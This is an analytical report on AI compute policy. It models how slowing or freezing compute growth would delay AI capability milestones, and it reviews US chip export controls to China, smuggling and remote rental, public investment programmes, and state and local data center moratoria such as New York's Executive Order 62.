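Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part of the model on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes, trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

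Across 30 data points from several benchmarks, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (the shared-slope R²). The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. This may be because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest one to make full use of its compute. Correcting for this raised the R² to 94.9%.

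The test covers only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. More importantly, it tests only how training compute affects capability when the methods stay the same. The results have no bearing on the disputed question of how a shortage of compute for experiments affects the search for better methods.

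The same data give an estimate of about 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress. This is close to the 3× in the example above, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9× to 37×.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons using OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by The Information. In those plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. Under the model, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

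The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate, a milestone that was due m years after the slowdown began arrives m ÷ k years after it began. If growth halves, for example, a milestone due one year into the slowdown arrives one year late, and one due four years in arrives four years late.

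Whitfill and colleagues also tried two changes to the model. In the first, human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress alongside compute. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI, they found that halving compute growth would then slow time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the second, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest. The delay in reaching one-week tasks then grows from two years to seven, so the result depends much more on whether the gains from compute diminish than on the role of human researchers.

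The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the progress of the six years since ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years. Neither forecast involves a new law, so any such slowdown is part of the default trajectory.

### Why the start date of a freeze matters so much

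The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model in which AI gradually takes over AI research. One milestone in the model is the automated coder, which a company reaches when it "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In early 2026, a member of the team used the model to see what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. The runs used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters:

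| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Freezing compute in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, while freezing compute in 2029 delays it by only one year.

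A few inputs explain most of the nine-year delay. The team assumes, based on surveys and interviews, that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Compute for experiments is growing about 3× a year, and the team expects this to slow to 2× by 2030. The human workforce is growing about 2× a year, slowing to 1.5×, but adding people helps less. These inputs imply that growing compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

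A freeze removes that 70%, but algorithmic progress slows only gradually. At first, researchers can run as many experiments as before, and they fall behind only because they don't get the extra chips they would otherwise have received. Over the first 12 years of the freeze, methods improve about half as fast as they would have. Because hardware is frozen too, overall progress is about a quarter as fast. This is close to the result in the third row of the table of hundredfold gains, where the same progress takes 3.7 times as long.

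Waiting until 2029 has a much smaller effect for two reasons. Developers would have two more years of new chips, and growth of about 3× a year would give them up to nine times as much compute for experiments. They would also be only about 1.2 years from the automated coder instead of 3.2, so there would be less progress left to slow down.

A complete stop at the start of 2027 is no longer realistic, since most of the US capacity due that year is already under construction. The project's forecasts have also moved earlier since the runs. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. When the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* later that year, the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the mid-2028 date is right, a freeze in 2027 would begin at most 18 months before the milestone, and its effect would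 be closer to that of the 2029 run than to the nine-year delay.

The project has since changed the model to account for the time it takes to train with new methods. A better method only improves training done after researchers find it, so a developer with few chips takes longer to benefit. In this version, cutting a developer's research compute by 90% and holding it there makes progress about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) than holding it at its full level.

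The slowdown depends on the same two quantities as in Whitfill and colleagues' model:

slowdown from a tenfold cut = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

If a tenfold cut makes research 2.5 times less productive, λ is about 0.4. The slowdown is then 2.5× if improvements barely get harder to find (β near zero), 5× if β is 1, and close to 10× if β is very large. When improvements quickly get harder to find, a developer can't make up for missing chips with better methods.

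The two groups' dates are hard to compare because one studied a gradual slowdown at OpenAI and the other a complete freeze. In both models, algorithmic progress depends mostly on growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume this, while the AI Futures Project bases it partly on surveys and interviews. The models differ more in what happens once AI does the research.

### How far better methods depend on chips

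Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is well above 1, a company that lacks chips can make up for the shortage with more or better researchers. If σ is near zero, extra researchers are of little use without more chips, and extra chips are of little use without more researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for frontier AI research and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the first, compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing amount of compute that frontier-scale experiments need, σ is about zero. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

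Small experiments can miss the value of methods that work best at large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Researchers limited to small experiments might have tried it and moved on. The paper also notes that compute and methods improved together throughout the period researchers study, so some of the progress they attribute to better methods may have been possible only because compute was growing.

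*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways in which a new method can raise capability. The method can help equally at every scale, so that a small developer gains as much as a large one, or it can make each additional unit of training compute more useful, so that the benefit grows with compute. Existing data don't show which kind is more common, because finding out would require comparing old and new methods at very different scales. If the second kind dominates, a compute freeze would make new methods less valuable as well as less frequent.

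Researchers would also adapt to a freeze. They could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, run experiments that use less compute, or work on ideas that need little testing. Companies have had less reason to do this while compute has been growing, so the historical data probably understate how well they could manage with less compute.

OpenAI's heavy spending on research compute in 2024 shows that experiments were worth paying for when chips were available, but it doesn't show how much progress the company would have lost without them. Randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute would give better evidence, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes plans for such trials.

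For now, the first version of the toy freeze looks too optimistic in assuming that algorithmic progress would continue at its usual speed without new chips. Progress would more plausibly slow to between a third and a half of that speed. This estimate assumes that people still do most of the research.

### When AI does the research

Software-driven acceleration means that AI improves AI methods fast enough to speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming in their main model that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. Their forecast applies only until such acceleration begins.

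Their equations can still show when it would begin. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that a method twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If researchers are the only input, progress speeds up over time when λ ÷ β is greater than 1, because the growing workforce then more than offsets the growing difficulty. If experiments matter too, and researchers account for a share α of the inputs, the condition becomes:

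α × (λ ÷ β) > 1

Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β and 0.67 for α. If researchers are the only input, the result is 0.95, just below the level at which progress would accelerate. If compute for experiments is also an input but stays fixed, the result is 0.64, and progress gradually slows. The outcome could therefore depend on compute for experiments, but the estimates are far too uncertain to settle this.

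*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. It relies on evidence from several areas of software, where doubling research effort has usually more than doubled performance, but that evidence comes from years when compute was also rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that economists have tested growth models of this kind on rates of a few percent a year, far below what such an acceleration would involve.

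The condition above counts AI researchers but ignores how good they are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology makes acceleration more likely in two ways, by producing more research per unit of compute and by reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. But the paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its results apply only if those shortages don't limit progress.

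AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labor and the compute for experiments and training. A limit on chips would therefore restrict AI labor as well as experiments and training, though not human labor. Under a freeze, chips used to run AI researchers would be unavailable for experiments or for serving customers.

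AI is already speeding up research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI doubled the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress in the toy case, methods would improve 9× a year instead of 3×. A hundredfold gain would then take 2.1 years with frozen hardware, slightly less than the 2.3 years it would take with growing hardware but without AI's help. The freeze would still delay the gain, which would take only 1.5 years with both AI's help and growing hardware.

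AI still does some parts of research poorly. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction also takes judgment, and nobody can quickly check whether the choice was right. If AI speeds up coding but not these decisions, both human judgment and compute will limit progress.

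The AI Futures Model includes a compute limit of this kind. No amount of AI coding labor can raise research effort by more than 15×, because experiments still need compute. In the model, AI can therefore speed up research greatly, and restricting chips can still have a large effect. If the limit were much higher, AI labor could make up for more of the missing chips.

### Current time horizons and the two forecasts

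Time horizons have grown much faster than either group's earlier trends implied. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 trend would bring it to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.

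METR published its latest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about 10× a year, compared with 3.3× on the trend of doubling every seven months.

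A month of work is about four work weeks, so one-month tasks are two doublings away. At the current pace, AI would complete them at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027, and at the old pace around the beginning of 2028. Whitfill and colleagues expected this to happen in 2029 even without a compute slowdown. If AI reaches the milestone before OpenAI's compute growth slows in 2028, the projected four-year delay would not occur, and the slowdown would affect later milestones instead.

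The faster growth also casts doubt on the fixed ratio between compute growth and time-horizon growth. The exponential growth rate of time horizons roughly doubled, so under a fixed ratio the growth rate of research compute would have had to double too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Developers were quickly raising the share of compute they used for it, so the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share became large. The latest doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

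Part of the growth in time horizons may come from how METR measures them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A power law fitted across the easier range would overstate how much the next tenfold increase in compute would lengthen time horizons.

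The measured tasks may also be easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizons OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. If time horizons on real research are this much shorter, full automation is further away than METR's trend suggests, and a compute slowdown would have more time to delay it.

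By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had supplemented its time-horizon forecasts with one based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2× at the time and 20× at the automated-coder milestone, with the gain (the speedup minus one) doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the gain a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This points to early 2028, in line with his other forecasts.

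### The date, the pace and the number of systems

To estimate a policy's effect with these models, suppose that a limit lowers the growth of a leading developer's research compute from 2.5× to 1.5× a year. For AI to go from doing a week of work to doing a year of work, its time horizon must double about 5.6 times, which takes 20 months at the current pace. With the limit, this would take 27 months if methods keep improving 3× a year, or 46 months if time-horizon growth falls in proportion to compute growth. The limit would therefore delay year-long tasks by 7 to 26 months.

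A limit on the world's total compute would take longer to have this effect, because a leading developer could at first take a larger share of the total or move chips from serving customers to research.

A late freeze on compute growth can still slow AI progress after the automated coder arrives, even if it does little to delay the automated coder itself. In the run that stops compute growth in 2029, the automated coder arrives only a year later, but the time from then to superintelligence grows from 1.3 years to 4. A policymaker who wants more time to test each new generation of AI may care more about the time after the automated coder than the time before it. According to AI Futures Project, an earlier freeze delays the automated coder more but adds less time between it and superintelligence.

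A limit also affects how many AI systems can run. If the compute needed to run a given model falls as fast as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, developers with a fixed number of chips could still run about three times as many copies each year, or about 27 times as many after three years. If hardware also grew 2.5× a year, they could run about 420 times as many after three years.

The cost of running existing AI would also keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if companies stop increasing their investment. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A spending freeze that allowed better chips would do little to keep today's capabilities expensive, and a freeze on chips themselves would only slow the decline in cost. Competition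 for scarce chips could still keep prices high for a while.

A freeze may not reduce the number of automated coders available when the first one arrives. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the world will have about a nineteenth of the chips in early 2030 that it would otherwise have had. Developers would need much better methods to build an automated coder with so few chips. If those methods reduce the compute needed to run a model as much as the compute needed to train it, the smaller stock of chips could run as many copies as the larger one would have. If they mainly reduce the compute needed for training, the world would have far fewer automated coders at first, and each company would have to choose between using them for its own research and renting them to customers.

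## What export controls and state investment have done

Governments have tried to influence where AI chips go since 2022, and researchers can now measure part of the result. US export controls have very probably reduced the compute available to Chinese companies, but there is little evidence that they have slowed the growth of total world compute. Public investment meant to speed up that growth is still small compared with what companies spend.

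### How the controls work

Sellers need a US license to ship AI chips above certain performance levels to China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because most AI chips come from Taiwan. Washington has changed the rules many times:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment to make them |
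| October 2023 | Covers slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and sales to China-based companies anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for most of the world, but the next administration declines to enforce it |
| Early 2026 | Allows licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, under conditions |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and adds license requirements for five more countries |

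The latest change closes a large gap. Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. Sellers now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a value of about 15,800, so the limit is only about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

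The five added countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and US-based companies are exempt. The Commerce Department bureau that issues the rules says the addition is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass several measures by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would ban exports of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China.

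### What the national shares can prove

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

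Ten percent of global AI compute was about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than the whole world had two years earlier.

China's low share does not by itself show that the controls worked, because nobody knows what its share would have been without them. The data begin in the same year as the controls, so there is no earlier period to compare with. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) notes that an older Epoch AI estimate gave China about 15%. That estimate predates the customs database, so the difference may come from the method.

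As a rough comparison, all countries other than the United States and China together received about 18% of the compute, although most could buy chips far more freely than China. They produce more than half of the world's economic output, while China produces about a sixth. Relative to the size of its economy, China therefore got nearly twice as much AI compute as these countries on average.

The US may lead mainly because the biggest buyers are American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They would probably have bought most of the chips under any export policy. But China has a much larger AI industry than most of the countries in the comparison, so without controls its share could have been well above 10%.

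The speed of China's chips is better evidence of the export controls' effect than the number of chips. According to 何, China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Weak demand would explain why China has few chips, but not why Chinese companies buy slower ones.

Chinese policy may explain part of the shortfall. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoid US chips even when licenses are available, possibly because the government wants them to buy from Huawei. The effect of such a policy is hard to separate from that of the controls, because the risk of losing access to US chips is a good reason to support a domestic supplier.

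### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

High-bandwidth memory is a major constraint on Huawei. Without foreign supplies, the company's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory by then and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined lead of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026) argue in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that export controls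 limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

Huawei's past output overstates what China can make alone. TSMC made the silicon for the vast majority of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, and Samsung supplied memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The controls on manufacturing therefore had less effect at first than they would have if companies had fully complied.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how large Chinese sites are. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use. They left out one zone with too little cooling for modern AI servers. They assumed that Huawei had filled each of the other buildings with the chips it was selling about four months before that building opened.

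This gives about 105,000 of the 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger reached this size in August 2026, two years after the largest US site did. The gap may widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about 4% of what Meta plans for its Hyperion site around then.

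China doesn't seem to lack buildings or electricity. Huawei could build and power a large campus at Horinger, but the chips there do less work for the same electricity. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while the average for all AI chips sold through 2025 is about 1.5 kilowatts, even with cooling included. This supports the view that chips are the bottleneck. But one site isn't enough to estimate a country's total compute, since Chinese companies may spread their chips over more locations.

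### Smuggled and rented chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. If Chinese compute grows 2.5× a year, losing that third would set it back by about five months.

Trade statistics provide some of the evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* argues that smuggling could explain this $3.2 billion gap. Gaps can also arise when goods pass through a third country or customs officers classify them differently. At $25,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 chips, so if the median estimate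 of 660,000 is right, most of the chips must have come by other routes.

SemiAnalysis separately estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, that is about a million H100e, which is within Epoch AI's range. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

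Chinese companies have been able to rent compute abroad more simply than they could smuggle chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the foreign compute they use remotely at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If China still holds 10% of a world stock of about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, renting adds about a fifth to the compute its companies can use. Customs records can't capture this compute because the chips are in other countries.

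The forecast came out a few weeks before the November rule, which could prevent much of the expected growth. The rule is a better test than the earlier controls because it has a clear starting date and applies to known locations. If data centers in Malaysia lose Chinese customers and quickly find new ones, the rule will have changed who uses the chips. If the data centers stay half empty or cancel orders, it will have reduced demand for new compute.

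Smuggling and renting weaken the controls, but they are also good evidence that the controls matter. Companies would have little reason to pay smugglers if they could legally buy all the chips they wanted.

### Whether the controls lowered the world total

One argument is that the controls only changed where AI chips are sold, because a shortage of wafers and memory limits how many can be made. Demand still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI notes, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it can't sell to China. World sales of AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023, the first full year of the controls, and about 2.5× a year after that.

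US policy is based on the assumption that buyers compete for the same chips. Companies that want to sell H200s to China have to certify that the sales won't reduce supply for US customers by delaying their orders or using factory capacity those orders need. The think tank IFP estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make in a year. If the certification works as intended, sales to China can only use spare capacity, and there should be little of that during a shortage.

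The opposing case is that supply would have grown more over several years without the controls. TSMC and the memory makers add capacity when they expect more orders, and Chinese companies would have been among their largest customers. With access to the best equipment, Chinese factories would also have increased production. Restricting that equipment means fewer Huawei chips are made, and it doesn't free up chips for anyone else.

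Nvidia couldn't always redirect its products either. In spring 2025 it took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory of the H20, a chip it had designed for China but suddenly needed a license to sell there. The loss of compute was small, since an H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100.

A simple calculation can limit the size of the disagreement. Call the compute sold since 2022 100 units, of which China has 10. Suppose that China would have held 20% without the controls. If buyers were competing for a fixed supply, China would have had 20 units and everyone else 80. If every extra Chinese chip would have been an addition to world production, everyone else would have kept 90 units, China would have had 22.5, and the world total would have been 112.5. At growth of 2.5× a year, the delays are:

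| China's share without controls | Delay for China if chips only moved | Delay for China if the extra chips were never made | Delay for the world if the extra chips were never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 months | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 9 months | 11 months | 7 weeks |
| 30% | 14 months | 18 months | 3 months |

The shares in the first column are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. The controls may have set China back by several months to a year and a half, while the delay for the world is probably a few weeks at most. The global delay would reach three months only if China had otherwise bought nearly four times as much compute without taking any chips from other buyers. That is very unlikely while TSMC is short of wafers.

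Export controls could have a larger effect on total global compute once chips become easier to get, because Nvidia would have fewer waiting customers to take the chips it can't sell to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would still be only about 9% of the computing power the world would add in 2026 if sales grew 2.5×.

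### Policies that push growth up

Governments also try to attract data centers or get them built faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including those that need more than 100 megawatts. The order also directed agencies to make federal land available, and the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

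Most large projects are on private land and also need state and local permits, so the order can remove only some of the delay. Faster permits bring compute online sooner only if there are enough chips to fill the buildings. During a chip shortage, faster permits mostly affect where companies install the chips.

Private spending is much larger than most public programs. US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. That is more than $400 billion a year. The CHIPS Act of 2022, the main US subsidy for chip factories, provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, equal to about five weeks of that investment.

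| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine large cloud companies, capital expenditure in 2026 | $957 billion |
| China's computing plan, yearly average | About $106 billion |
| OpenAI, compute in 2026 | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic, compute in the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
| EU gigafactories, total | About €30 billion |

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven "gigafactories", which are large computing centers, for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion). OpenAI expects to spend more than that on compute in 2026 alone. At a recent cost of about $60 billion per GW, the €30 billion would buy a little under 0.6 GW across all seven sites, while SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027.

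A blueprint from the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposes raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030. The world's stock of AI compute could reach 137 million H100e by the end of 2027. Fifteen percent of that would be about 20 million, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Building that much from nothing would cost around $900 billion at recent prices. Europe already has some of this compute, but the world's stock will keep growing until 2030, which will raise the amount needed to reach 15%. The gigafactories could supply only a few percent of what the target requires, so companies would have to supply nearly all the rest.

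Gulf governments have money and energy but need US permission to buy advanced AI chips. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. That November, the United States authorized state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Together those chips would amount to about 177,000 H100 equivalents, or a little over 1% of the compute the world added in 2025. Gulf funds also invest in American data centers, so their spending doesn't necessarily put compute in the Gulf. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could disrupt these investments, though it probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute.

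China has the largest public plan. Hart reports that its industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS (9,800 × 10^18 operations per second) of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment planned over five years. That sum may include private money. If the target is measured in 16-bit operations, as China's official figures for 2025 were, it equals about 10 million H100e.

China's target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by the end of 2030 is less ambitious than it sounds. Tao cites a forecast of 1,037 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025, so the target requires growth of just under 1.6× a year. If the world's stock grows faster than that, China's share will fall even if it meets the target.

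Chinese planning has had a clearer effect on where data centers go within the country. The "East Data, West Computing" program steers them from the crowded east toward western and northern regions with cheaper energy, and Horinger is in one of its designated clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the program also set a national target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025, measured in 32-bit operations.

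Public money speeds up the world's build-out only if it pays for compute that companies wouldn't have built anyway. If Europe spent all of the EU's €30 billion on such compute in a single year, the money would add less than 4% to the capital expenditure of the nine largest cloud companies and put the world's stock of compute about nine days ahead of schedule. China's plan could put the stock up to six weeks ahead if all the money went to compute that wouldn't otherwise be built and bought as much per dollar as it does elsewhere, but export controls keep Chinese buyers from getting the most powerful chips.

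## What bans and pauses on data centers have done

While the US government tries to speed up data center permits, a growing number of states, counties and towns are trying to slow construction. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers, and in November voters favored restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These limits have hardly affected the growth of AI compute so far, because most of them apply where developers had planned little construction. They could have a larger effect from 2028 if they spread to the states where most construction is planned.

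### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, which stops New York's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts (MW) or more. The order is narrower than the construction ban many headlines described. The law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that projects can still go ahead if they need only local approval or if the agency had judged their applications complete before July 14. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

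Hochul's office announced that the pause would last "up to one year", but Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order has no deadline. The pause ends when another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality and noise.

The legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4. It had not yet reached Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

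| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main size threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Projects that escape it | Applications complete before July 14 | Projects already under construction when the law takes effect |
| Other rules | Agencies study new standards and charges | Separate electricity and water rates, public hearings, renewable energy and labor rules |
| Status in early December | In force | Unsigned |

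The order is stricter than the bill in one respect. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order does not exempt projects under construction, so a developer who has started building but still needs a state permit has to wait.

The real estate news service Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put New York's pipeline of data center projects at $10 billion, much of it at an early stage. At the recent cost of about $60 billion per gigawatt (GW), $10 billion would pay for only 170 MW. The pipeline may be larger, because cost estimates for planned sites can leave out the chips. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia lists a proposed 800 MW campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, at $8 billion, or $10 billion per GW, which is far too little to include AI chips. At that price,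 New York's pipeline would come to about 1 GW.

A gigawatt is about 2% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027. Losing that gigawatt would set the world's stock of compute back by about five days. The actual delay is probably shorter, since few early-stage projects would have opened that year.

Hochul's order cites a much larger number, nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for a grid connection in May. Most of these will probably never become data centers, because applying is cheap compared with building. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of that was phantom data center demand.

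New York was also a small market to begin with. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW of operating capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. High electricity prices had already kept many developers away.

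### Maine's veto and the local moratoria

Maine nearly imposed a statewide moratorium before New York did. Its legislature approved one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted less than 5 MW of planned capacity in the state. The project Mills wanted to protect was presumably too small or too uncertain to add much to that count.

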